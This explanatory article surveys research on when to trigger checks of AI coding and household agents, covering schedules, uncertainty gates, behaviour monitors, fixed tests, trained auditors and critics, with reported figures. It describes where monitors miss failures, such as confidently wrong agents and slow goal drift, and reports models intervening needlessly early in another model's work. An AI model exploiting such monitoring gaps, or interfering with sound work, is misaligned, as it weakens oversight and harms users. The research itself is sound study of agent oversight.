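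These rates are encouraging, but they don't measure accuracy directly. An engineer may ignore a false alarm without marking it incorrect. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) notes that applying a suggested edit or closing a discussion doesn't show that the change repaired the fault. Neither company reports how many faults its reviewer missed. OpenAI chose to accept more missed faults to reduce false alarms, because developers might stop using a reviewer that often wasted their time.

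In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured missed faults using 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All the patches passed SWE-bench's tests, but after applying stricter tests and checking the labels, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

Three Claude models then reviewed every patch in fresh sessions. They could read the original issue, inspect the project, and write and run their own tests. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

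| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all the settings, including medium effort, the models accepted 290 of the 495 wrong patches they reviewed (59%) and rejected 27 of the 315 correct ones (9%). In most cases where they rejected a wrong patch, they identified the fault that the stricter tests had exposed.

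The results don't show how often the companies' own systems miss faults. Shen and colleagues chose faulty patches that had already passed one set of tests, and their Opus reviews cost about nine cents on average, far less than a review by Anthropic's group of agents. The labels are also uncertain, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those 32 patches, the data no longer clearly show that higher effort reduced missed faults for any of the three models.

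## What should start a check: a schedule, the agent or a measured signal

A schedule guarantees that a check takes place, but not that it is careful. Agents do stop to ask for help, but mostly about questions they have already identified as unresolved. Measured signals can avoid most of the work of constant review, but those based on an agent's uncertainty don't start a check when the agent is confident but wrong. Signals based on behaviour or on fixed tests avoid that problem, though each catches only some kinds of failure.

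### Checks on a schedule

The main argument for a schedule is that it starts a check whether or not anyone doubts the work. It would therefore lead to a check on even the coding agent, which never questions its reading of the bug report.

Scheduled checks can achieve little when the agent reviews itself, as Huang's test of a checklist every three steps shows. Two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, each worked on 60 problems, from software repairs to competition maths. The checklist covered the state of the work, its consistency, its assumptions, its direction and what to do next.

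In an audit of 100 of these reflections, 90 were stock replies that the work was on track. Reflecting changed the answer in only one run, which was Qwen's. The checklist didn't improve either model's results on any of the six kinds of task. The extra text also caused a quarter of Llama's runs to be cut off before they finished.

The audit doesn't show how many of the 90 clean verdicts were wrong. But the two models averaged about 15% on the larger problem set the test came from, so many of the runs that passed their own checks were probably failing.

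In this test, the models reviewed their own work on an external schedule. They had no new evidence, and the harness did nothing with their replies. Huang blames this arrangement, and also criticises the schedule for interrupting even when there was no need. The test can't separate these causes because it didn't include the same schedule with a different reviewer. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones might make better use of a checklist.

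### A separate judge at the end of each cycle

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, put a separate agent in charge of a regular check. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how the company ran hundreds of agents on one project. At first, all the agents had equal status, and they avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes. Cursor then divided the work:

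1. Planners explore the code and create tasks.
2. Workers each complete one task without coordinating with the others.
3. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether the work should continue.
4. The next cycle starts fresh.

Lin says this design solved most of the coordination problems and kept any single agent from focusing too narrowly. In one trial, the agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code.

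This is limited evidence for scheduled review, because Cursor introduced the judge, the division of labour and the fresh starts together and reported no controlled comparison. According to Willison's blog post about the project, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the judge decided only whether the project was complete. It could do that correctly without finding a mistake in the code.

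The fresh starts may have mattered more than the judge's verdicts. Lin writes that the system still needs periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision. Clearing an agent's context is a different remedy from reviewing its work, although the same schedule can trigger both.

Cursor also tried an agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. With hundreds of workers running at once, a required check can hold up a lot of sound work.

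Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Human reviewers can therefore complete a scheduled check without thinking about it, as can happen with surgical checklists.

### When the agent stops or a person steps in

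The argument for letting the agent decide when to ask is that it processes every step as it happens and may detect an ambiguous request before anyone else does.

An Anthropic study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how often Claude Code stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers.

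Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the most common reasons Claude Code stopped and people interrupted it. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gather diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%). People interrupted to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions), because the agent seemed stuck or slow (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%).

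These figures show that agents can recognise some gaps in their knowledge. But the listed reasons all concern questions that the agent knew were open. The coding agent would need to discover that it had settled an earlier question wrongly, and none of the reasons involves that. The figures also count stops rather than errors, so they don't show how many mistakes the questions prevented or how many runs went wrong without the agent asking a question.

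As people gained experience with the agent, the share of sessions they ran with full automatic approval rose from about 20% to over 40%. They also interrupted it more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9% according to jc-aiwiki, an online wiki. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it matters. The Greek Courier cautions that some of the shift may just reflect people changing the default settings to suit their preferences.

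A person who steps in only when needed avoids approval fatigue but has to notice that something is wrong. Someone watching the coding agent would have little reason to interrupt unless they compared its changes with the bug report.

### When a check is worth its cost

A measured signal could start a check without relying on the agent or an observer to raise a doubt. Park, Im and Kwon derive a rule for this in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026). A check with expected gain *G* and cost *c* has an expected net benefit of *G* − *c*, while skipping it has a net benefit of zero, so the check is worth making only when *G* is greater than *c*.

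To estimate the gain, let *P* be the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, *ρ* the chance that the critic corrects a wrong action, and *γ* the benefit of a correction. The expected gain is then about *Pργ*, and the check is worth making when

*P* > *c* / (*ργ*)

Suppose a critic corrects half of the wrong actions, and each correction raises the chance of completing the task by 20 percentage points. If the drawbacks of a call are equivalent to losing 2 points, the harness should call the critic when the next action's chance of being wrong exceeds 2 / (0.5 × 20), or 20%.

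This formula leaves out the harm a critic can do to correct actions. If it spoiled 5% of them, at a loss of 20 points each, the expected gain would be 10*P* − (1 − *P*) points, and the threshold would rise from 20% to about 27%. A critic that often disrupts good work should therefore review fewer steps, even if calling it takes no extra resources.

### Using uncertainty to call a critic

The harness can't observe *P*, so Park and colleagues estimate it from the agent's uncertainty. Their system, SAG, works in environments that supply a list of allowed actions. It assigns each action a share based on the model's probabilities for the words in that action, and the shares add up to 1.

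SAG calculates two quantities from these shares. The first is normalised entropy, which is 0 when one action has the whole share and 1 when all actions are equally likely. For *n* actions with shares *q*, it is

*H* = −Σ *q* ln *q* / ln *n*

The second quantity flags a near-tie. It is 1 if the logarithms of the two largest shares differ by less than 0.2, meaning the leading action is less than about 1.22 times as likely as the runner-up, and 0 otherwise. SAG adds the two quantities and calls the critic if the total exceeds 0.4.

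| Shares of three actions | Entropy term | Log difference between the top two | Flag | Score | Critic called? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.88 | Yes |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.34 | 2.42 | 0 | 0.34 | No |

A near-tie always triggers the critic, because the flag alone exceeds the threshold. This matters when the list of actions is long. If an agent splits all its probability equally between two of 30 actions, the entropy term is only about 0.20, but the flag still triggers the critic.

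In one example, an agent had to buy a red T-shirt for less than $20. It saw one for $25 and one for $18, and slightly favored the $25 one. Because the two options were almost tied, SAG called the critic, which rejected the $25 shirt as over budget and chose the $18 one.

The method needs access to the model's probabilities and a list of possible actions. It would be harder to apply to a coding agent, which can write any command.

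### What the gate and the training each added

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, SAG raised success on the ALFWorld household tasks from 24.6% to 78.3%. It used about 56,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, compared with 55,000 for the agent without a critic. But SAG also keeps training the agent on its successful runs, so the comparison reflects both the critic and the training.

A separate test of the same model on 140 tasks outside its training set measured each change.

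| Agent | Without the critic | With the critic, called by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 70.7% |
| After training | 43.4% | 80.9% |

The gated critic added 45.0 percentage points without any training, more than the 17.7 points that training added without the critic. Part of that smaller gain also came from the critic, because the training used runs in which it had helped. On the main set of tasks, an agent trained only on its unaided successes reached 30.2%.

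Most of this benefit came from having a critic, and the gate mainly reduced token use. Calling the critic at every step also helped a lot, but took about five times as many tokens as SAG. It is less clear how much the gate improved the success rate, because the paper gives two figures for a critic called at every step with the same model, 62.0% in one table and 74.8% in another. SAG's lead was therefore either 16.3 points or 3.5.

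In 11 of 12 comparisons across four model sizes and three sets of tasks, the gated critic did better than one that ran at every step. On ALFWorld, its lead shrank from 10.4 points with the smallest model to 1.0 with the largest. Park and colleagues also compared it with no critic, but not with one that ran equally often at regular intervals. Their results therefore don't show whether triggering the critic by uncertainty works better than running it on a sparse schedule.

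SAG's critic succeeded where Huang's checklist failed, even though it wasn't an independent reviewer. It was the same model as the agent with a different prompt, and it could read the agent's reasoning. One difference is that the critic had to choose a specific next action, which the harness then carried out, whereas Huang's models could write that everything was fine and continue. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

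### Agents that are confidently wrong

An agent that has fixated on a wrong idea may have no uncertainty to measure. If the coding agent gave a 90% share to treating the bug as a display fault, its scores could look like the second row of the first table, and SAG would not call the critic. Its later steps would be consistent with that reading, so its scores might then show even less uncertainty.

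Park and colleagues acknowledge that their gate can miss an agent that is confidently wrong. Their derivation assumes that the model's shares match each action's true chance of being right, which is false in these cases.

In a small test, the score was informative but not safe to rely on alone. Researchers compared the agent's preferred action with that of a program built to solve the tasks, for 178 decisions in a simple grid world. The two disagreed on 45.5% of the decisions in the highest-scoring quarter and 17.8% in the lowest, so a low score didn't guarantee agreement. Some of the disagreements may have been between equally good actions.

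### Monitors that watch behaviour

A monitor can instead look for unusual behaviour. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) trained monitors only on successful runs, so the training needed no examples of failure. The monitors track what the agent writes, which tools it calls, how long each step takes and whether a tool returns an error.

The main monitor predicts what the next step will look like and measures how far the real step differs from the prediction. It then keeps a running total:

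new total = max(0, old total + surprise − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 2. One step with a surprise of 1 adds only 0.5 to the total, but five such steps in a row bring it to 2.5 and set off the alarm. The monitor can therefore detect a series of mildly odd steps. It takes less than a thousandth of a second per step, so a harness can run it all the time.

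Dubey planted several kinds of failure in agents' runs. The table shows the range of detection rates across collections of runs that used different models and frameworks.

| Planted failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool errors build up | 17–100% |
| The agent abruptly changes goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| A tool result arrives in a broken format | 5–50% |
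| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor was best at detecting changes in the agent's behaviour, and poor at detecting bad information that left that behaviour unchanged. Adding measurements of the content of tool results raised detection of such information from 28% to 59%. Every monitor of this kind still missed slow drift away from the goal.

Measuring the model's uncertainty, using the probabilities it assigned to its own words, contributed almost nothing to the main monitor. When Dubey removed these measurements, the monitor's AUROC did not change in the four collections that included them.

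When one of these monitors was calibrated on one model and used on another, it did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.53) and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised its AUROC to 0.89. Developers may therefore have to collect new examples of successful runs whenever they change the model or its tools.

The other problem is that natural failures were much harder to detect than planted ones. Of 30 runs without planted errors, 11 failed. The monitors caught only one of three cases in which the agent made up a count, and ranked the failed runs as no more suspicious than the successful ones. Seven of the failed runs ended without an answer, and a five-line program that checked for one caught all seven.

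This kind of monitor might well miss the coding agent's mistake too. The agent reads files, edits them and runs tests in the usual order, just as it would if it were fixing the right bug.

### Fixed tests of the result

The success of the five-line program suggests that a check could also start when a run fails a test of something that should be true, rather than when the run looks unusual. Dubey wrote one test that recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results it received, and another that confirms the agent made every tool call the task requires.

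On the same runs, the total test alone caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Both tests together caught 96% of failures. The behaviour monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63 healthy runs. Dubey designed the tests after looking at failures in these runs, so a further 120 runs are a fairer trial. In those, the total test caught 54% of failures and the two tests together caught 93%, again without a false alarm.

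The tests worked so well because the tasks had totals to recalculate and a known list of required calls. For each new kind of task, someone has to identify a condition that a test can check. For the coding agent, it could be that an invoice with two discount codes shows the right total. If a person wrote that test from the bug report, it would catch the misreading.

Agents can also write their own alarms, with mixed results so far. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) found that the checks agents build into their programs miss many failures and raise false alarms. In one set of tasks, among one model's programs that included a check, half sounded an alarm every simulated day, whether or not anything had changed. The stronger models wrote better checks when explicitly asked for one. The samples for each model were small, but the result suggests some agents can write a useful check but don't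 until prompted.

Dubey also examined what to do after a test fails. In 55 failed runs, the harness returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. The table shows how often these runs then succeeded.

| What the agent received after going back | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to recheck its work | 36% |
| The name of the test that failed | 45% |
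| The detailed finding, with figures | 36% |

The 16% measures how much of the recovery came from simply having another try. After Dubey corrected for the number of methods tested, only naming the failed test clearly beat this baseline. Giving the agent detailed findings did no better than naming the test, even though the findings contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases. The agent could often correct itself once it was told where to look, as in Shinn's programming experiments.

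Across all 120 runs in this trial, telling the agent which test had failed raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. The tests never flagged a successful run, so this feedback disrupted none. External tests triggered the repairs, but the original agent made them.

### An auditor that reads every step

A trained reviewer might recognise mistakes that follow no unusual pattern and break no rule a programmer could write in advance. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a run as it unfolds. After each step, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies the mistaken step, the agent responsible and the reason.

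This combines two triggers. A schedule starts the auditor after every step, and the auditor's alarm can then start a repair. The auditor never sees later steps or the outcome, so it can't benefit from hindsight.

The researchers collected 2,272 runs of teams of agents working on maths, coding and search tasks. About half succeeded without a serious mistake, and the rest failed. For each failure, the researchers identified the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, could have led to success. In one failed run, the task was to find where a hotel was, but the search agent returned the hotel's name and the managing agent passed it on as the answer.

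The first training stage used pairs of histories that ended just before and just after a decisive error. It taught the model to continue if the error had not yet happened and to raise an alarm if it had. The second stage rewarded the model for naming the correct step and agent, with partial credit for close answers.

The table shows results on 169 sound runs and 163 failed ones that the researchers kept out of training.

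| Auditor | Sound runs with a false alarm | Failed runs with the right step named |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 46.2% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% |

General-purpose models did badly partly because checking every step gives a reviewer many chances to be wrong. If a reviewer had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, it would interrupt about 76% of error-free 28-step runs. At 1% per step, it would still interrupt about 25%. A frequent schedule therefore needs a reviewer with a very low false-alarm rate, or one whose false alarms do little harm.

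AgentForesight detected 125 of the 163 failures. Its alarm typically came one step after the decisive error, which left little time for the mistake to spread.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an uncertainty trigger built on the same base model. It raised an alarm at the first step where the model assigned too low a probability to the words. Its F1 score, counting only exactly located errors, was 14.1 out of 100, compared with 21.1 for asking the untrained model directly and 66.4 for AgentForesight. Part of the gap with AgentForesight comes from training, because the uncertainty trigger had none on these failures.

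They also present their results as evidence that outside auditing works better than self-reflection. Without training, the auditor's base model scored only 23.4 when asked whether each step contained a critical error. But GPT-5.4-mini, a different model, had produced the runs, so the base model wasn't reviewing its own work. The comparison shows that training an auditor helps, but not whether an outside auditor does better than a model checking itself.

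To test repairs, the researchers removed everything from the step the auditor blamed onward, gave the responsible agent the auditor's explanation and let the run continue. This rescued 107 of the 163 failed runs (65.6%), compared with 98 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the auditor and 72 with GPT-4.1.

These recovery rates probably overstate how much all three auditors helped. The test had no comparison group that simply tried again, and retrying alone rescued 16% of runs in Dubey's experiment. About two thirds of the failures in the full collection came from errors that the researchers had planted, and replacing a planted mistake may be easier than correcting an agent's own misunderstanding. The test also covered only failed runs, so it did not measure how many sound runs GPT-4.1's frequent false alarms would have spoiled.

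AgentForesight's F1 score was also lower where natural failures were more common. It was 77.4 on maths and 78.9 on coding, where most or all failures came from planted errors, but 48.7 on search and general-assistant tasks, where most were natural. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

### Using a cheap signal to call a judge

A harness can run a cheap monitor continuously and call a more expensive judge only when the monitor finds something suspicious. This could work well because the two often catch different failures. In tests by Dubey, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected all 21 cases in which an agent had changed its goal, but only 18% of those in which an agent had received corrupted information. The behaviour monitor caught all the corrupted-information cases in the same set of runs.

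In a simulation, Dubey first assumed that the judge would catch 90% of failures. The combined system then made about 8% as many calls as a judge that read every step and kept about 82% of its detection. The real judge caught only 55% of failures. With that figure, the combined system still made far fewer calls but kept only 43% of the detection.

In such a system, the judge reviews only what the monitor sends it. If the coding agent behaves normally, its run never reaches the judge, even if the judge is good at comparing code with bug reports. Adding a few scheduled reviews would send some of these runs to the judge and use far fewer resources than reviewing every step.

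## When in a run a check helps, and when it does harm

Sending more runs to a judge also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agent fails, how well it responds to correction and when the interruption comes. In one set of experiments, interruptions in the first two steps caused nearly all the harm. In the one study that tried every step, help worked best around the middle of the run. Failure is usually easiest to recognise at the end, but an irreversible action has to be checked before the agent takes it, even if the signs of failure are still weak.

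### How often an agent must fail before a check pays

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran the same tasks with and without a critic that interrupts the agent. The accounting is the same as for self-critique, but it starts from *p*, the share of runs that fail without the critic. With recovery rate *r* and disruption rate *d*, the success rate changes by

*p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

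The critic therefore helps overall only if

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the small model Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The critic turned about 12% of would-be failures into successes (the recovery rate) and about 56% of would-be successes into failures (the disruption rate). At those rates, the critic helps only if the agent would fail more than 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12), or 82%, of the time without it. At a failure rate of 89%, the gain in success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent failed 40% of the time and the other two rates stayed the same, the critic would lower its success rate by about 29 points.

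The formula only tallies outcomes, so it always holds for the runs that supplied the rates, but predicting new runs is harder. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94.2% of the time. The pilot's rates would imply a gain of about 8 points there, but the best version of the critic added 2.8. The 0.56 was a rough estimate because an agent that succeeds on one task in ten provides few successes in which to measure disruption.

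### An accurate critic that made an agent worse

The critic was a small model trained to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the run would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The harness could intervene up to three times per run.

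The table shows success rates on HotPotQA, using the critic's unadjusted predictions.

| Agent | Critic's AUROC for this agent | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.98 | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.97 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.90 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

MiniMax lost 26 points when the harness undid its actions and 29 when it received warnings. It coped much worse with interruptions than the other models did, and the share of its runs that ended without any answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. The critic was somewhat less accurate for MiniMax than for the others, but its AUROC was still high at 0.90. The number of interruptions doesn't explain the difference either, since the critic interrupted MiniMax about 2.8 times per task and GLM about 2.5 times.

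In every HotPotQA run that the critic spoiled, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. One question asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen had the answer immediately, but the critic objected, so Qwen started searching. The critic then objected to the search too, and Qwen used up its steps without answering.

Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against interrupting an agent in its first two steps, but waiting longer does not always help. On HotPotQA, Qwen scored 53% when interruptions were allowed only after step 5, about the same as with the critic's best setting (54%) and below the 57% it reached alone. On ALFWorld, where Qwen nearly always fails, success rose from 5.8% with no critic to between 6.9% and 7.9% when the critic could undo actions at any point, but fell to 4.3% when it could undo them only after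 step 5. Early interruptions seem to do the most harm when the agent's first answer is usually right.

Predicting failures more accurately would not have helped much. If the critic had interrupted only the HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points, because most of those runs still failed after the interruption. The remedies were crude, since neither told the agent what was wrong. When the researchers replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

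### Why the risk of failure is a poor guide

Intervening in a run that is likely to fail doesn't always improve its chances. Suppose two household agents each have an 80% chance of failing. One is searching the wrong room but has plenty of steps left, while the other has almost no steps left. Handing the task to a stronger model could rescue the first run but would be wasted on the second.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how common such cases are. They replayed ALFWorld runs by two small models up to a chosen point, and from there separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. When the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting 48%. Recalibrating the risk estimates could not separate these cases, because it changes the estimates but not the runs' ranking by risk.

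The researchers then trained a controller on what happened after each choice. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, this controller handed over 35% of runs, and the agent's overall success rate was 45%. A controller based on the risk of failure handed over 48% of runs, with a success rate of 37%, and handing over every run gave 40%. The improvement was much smaller on GSM8K and HotpotQA, where the only available help was having the same model verify its answer, because a better trigger can't add much when the check itself helps little.

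A model's uncertainty is a poor guide for a similar reason. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, gave three small models extra computation to try out several possible actions and pick the best. On FEVER, a set of fact-checking tasks, Llama-3.1 tended to benefit more from this search when it was more uncertain (correlation +0.43), while Phi-3.5 tended to benefit less (−0.16).

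Their explanation is that uncertainty has two sources. An agent may be choosing between several workable options, in which case trying them out helps. Or it may lack the information it needs, in which case more attempts just build on the same poor context. Suppose the benefit rises with uncertainty at a rate β in the first kind of situation and falls at a rate α in the second. If the second kind makes up a share *q* of all situations, the overall relationship is roughly

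β − (α + β)*q*

When α and β are equal, the relationship turns negative once *q* exceeds one half. SAG, a system that calls a critic when an agent is uncertain, is built on the assumption that the relationship is always positive.

Their own method, DIAL, learns the direction separately for each task and model:

1. At randomly chosen steps, it tries both the agent's usual action and the extra search from the same saved state, and records which turned out better.
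2. It describes each of these states by features such as the step number, the model's uncertainty and the number of available actions.
3. It fits a simple formula that predicts from these features when the search will help.

DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model. Reversing the directions it had learned lowered its success rate by 23 to 37 points on the three tasks with the strongest signals and by less than 3 points on the other three.

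These results are better evidence about when to intervene than about how much a critic would add. DIAL's search ranks possible actions with the environment's own scoring function, as Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Uncertainty to Action*, and an agent doing real work rarely has such a function.

### Intervening at every step

Li and colleagues tested the timing of help most directly. They replayed a recorded run up to a given step, inserted one message and let the agent finish. They repeated this for every step except the last and for each of four kinds of help. This produced about 82,000 new endings for 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop.

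The four kinds of help were:

- **Reflection:** The agent's own model compares its progress with the goal, and the message tells it to do so again before every later action.
- **Critic feedback:** A critic checks the work in a copy of the environment. If it finds a fault, it sends a critique and a corrected next action.
- **A stronger model:** DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the next action, which the agent carries out unchanged.
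- **Notes on past failures:** The agent's own model reads the run alongside a list of mistakes the agent has made on other tasks. It sends a diagnosis and suggested next steps, followed by the list.

The researchers trained a separate trigger for each kind of help to decide when to use it. The table shows how many points each combination added to Gemma's score. The first figure is for a trigger that read the finished run and rolled it back to the chosen step, and the second is for one that decided during the run.

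| Help | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |
| Critic feedback | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| Stronger model | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Notes on past failures | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |

Notes on past failures did best in all six comparisons, averaging 6.5 points. Reflection, the method closest to plain self-critique, averaged 2.4. Both used the agent's own model as the reviewer, so the notes probably did better because they brought in lessons from outside the run. The stronger model may have added less because it chose only one action before the weaker agent took over again. Using the trigger to select the kind of help at each step as well worked no better than always using the notes.

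Every kind of help harmed runs that were succeeding. When the researchers intervened at a random step of a successful AppWorld run, the completion rate fell by up to 14 points on average for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of help. A successful run already has the top score, so it can only get worse, and some of these runs might have failed because the agent had to redo the later steps. But intervening once in every run also lowered Qwen's performance on AppWorld by 9.9 points, although it raised Qwen's success rate on ALFWorld from 52.5% to 69.0%.

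### Finding the step where help works

Li and colleagues calculated 14 measures of the model's uncertainty at each step. Together, these distinguished failing AppWorld runs from successful ones moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that were better at identifying failing runs tended, if anything, to be worse at identifying the step where help would work.

Asking the model whether the step it had just taken was correct was the most consistent way to find the steps where the notes helped most, but it still worked poorly. Within a failed run, the ranking of steps it produced typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much the notes helped at each step. As a way to spot a failing run, the same question was among the weakest for Gemma and slightly worse than guessing for Qwen.

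Locating the agent's mistake did not show the best time to intervene either. In AppWorld runs that an intervention could rescue, intervening helped most in the middle of the run, but a judge reviewing the run afterward usually placed the first error in the last third. Intervening at steps the judge called wrong gained less than intervening at steps it called correct. This may be because a visible error often results from an earlier gap in the agent's knowledge, and by the time the error appears, the agent has less time to recover.

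The middle of the run is unlikely to be the best time for a check in every task. The decisive error often came early in the command-line failures that Zhao and colleagues studied, as it does for the coding agent. A message at step 15 could still help if it sent the agent back to the bug report, even though nothing is wrong with step 15 itself.

Interventions after the first added little. In live AppWorld runs with Gemma, the researchers allowed up to five per run, but for every trigger that improved results, the first intervention alone provided at least 70% of the best gain.

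### A trigger with a limit on false alarms

From these measurements, Li and colleagues built a trigger called VoS, short for Value of Steering. It uses the notes on past failures and works as follows:

1. A model learns from the replayed runs to predict how much an intervention at each step would change the final score. It sees only the 14 uncertainty measures and the step number.
2. The developer sets a limit on the share of successful runs that the trigger may interrupt. The researchers chose limits between 5% and 30%, using the training runs.
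3. For each successful training run, the system finds the highest predicted benefit at any step. It sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these runs would exceed it.
4. On a new run, VoS intervenes only if the predicted benefit reaches the threshold.

For example, with 100 successful training runs and a limit of 10%, the threshold would let through the ten with the highest predictions. The limit is only a target, because new runs may differ from the training runs.

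VoS improved on the unaided agent in all 12 combinations of task, model and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. It beat the best of five earlier triggers in 11 of the 12 combinations. Nearly half of the total gain came from Qwen on ALFWorld, where success rose from 52.5% to 71.1% when VoS acted during the run and to 78.4% when it acted afterwards. Without those two results, the average gain was 4.9 points.

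Part of the improvement also came from giving the agent another try. The researchers measured this by returning the agent to the same step and letting it continue without a message. After they subtracted that effect, Gemma's gain on ALFWorld from rolling back finished runs fell from 10.7 points to 5.0, and Qwen's small gain on AppWorld from help during the run disappeared.

Without its limit on false alarms, VoS intervened in almost every run, and the gain shrank in nine of the 12 combinations. Predicting the benefit of help also worked better than predicting failure. When it acted after the run, a version of VoS trained to predict failure raised Gemma's AppWorld score from 69.0% to 69.3%, compared with 73.4% for the full version.

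VoS needs access to the model's word probabilities, and developers would have to replay many runs for each new agent, task and kind of help. *Learn then Bet* (2026) also proposes a trigger with an error budget that trades missed failures against false interventions, but people can read its rules.

### How much the early part of a run reveals

A trigger can act early only if failing runs already look different from successful ones. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 147,002 runs by coding agents. They examined each run after 20,000 tokens, when 87.5% of the agents in the main collection had run a test and about a third had edited code.

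Their predictors could partly separate difficult tasks from easy ones. But when an agent had attempted the same task several times, they predicted which attempts would succeed only about as well as chance (AUROC about 0.50). A high overall score for an early monitor may therefore show only that it can identify hard tasks, which it could do before the agent starts. The predictors used action counts, short stretches of text and a small trained model. A reviewer that compared the agent's changes with the bug report might detect more.

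The researchers also compared restarting unpromising runs with letting them continue, under the same total budget. Continuing solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of 224 settings. A restart discards everything the agent has learned and done, and leaves less of the budget for the new attempt.

Keeping some of that work can improve the result. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding runs that looked likely to fail and restarted them with the edits already made. This raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%. The coding agent might not benefit from keeping its edits, since they all follow from the misreading.

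Search agents also give little early warning of wrong answers. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence after every step of their work on difficult research questions. At the end of a run, this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the uncertainty measures, including this one, did better than 0.60.

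The main reason seems to be that agents change direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, 87% of runs contained at least one clear change of approach, and the average was 8.5. An agent's low confidence in an idea is a poor predictor of the outcome if the agent is about to drop that idea. Restarting runs that finished with low confidence worked better than intervening during the run. This favours a late check, but the remedy also differed, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Confidence stated at the end of a run is not always this useful, and in Mehta's tests on HotpotQA it was close to worthless.

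Models tend to intervene too soon when they can choose the timing. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models watched another model work through brain teasers and could step in at any time. Most stepped in on about 90% of the problems, including ones the other model would have got right alone. They typically did so less than a fifth of the way through, earlier than people did.

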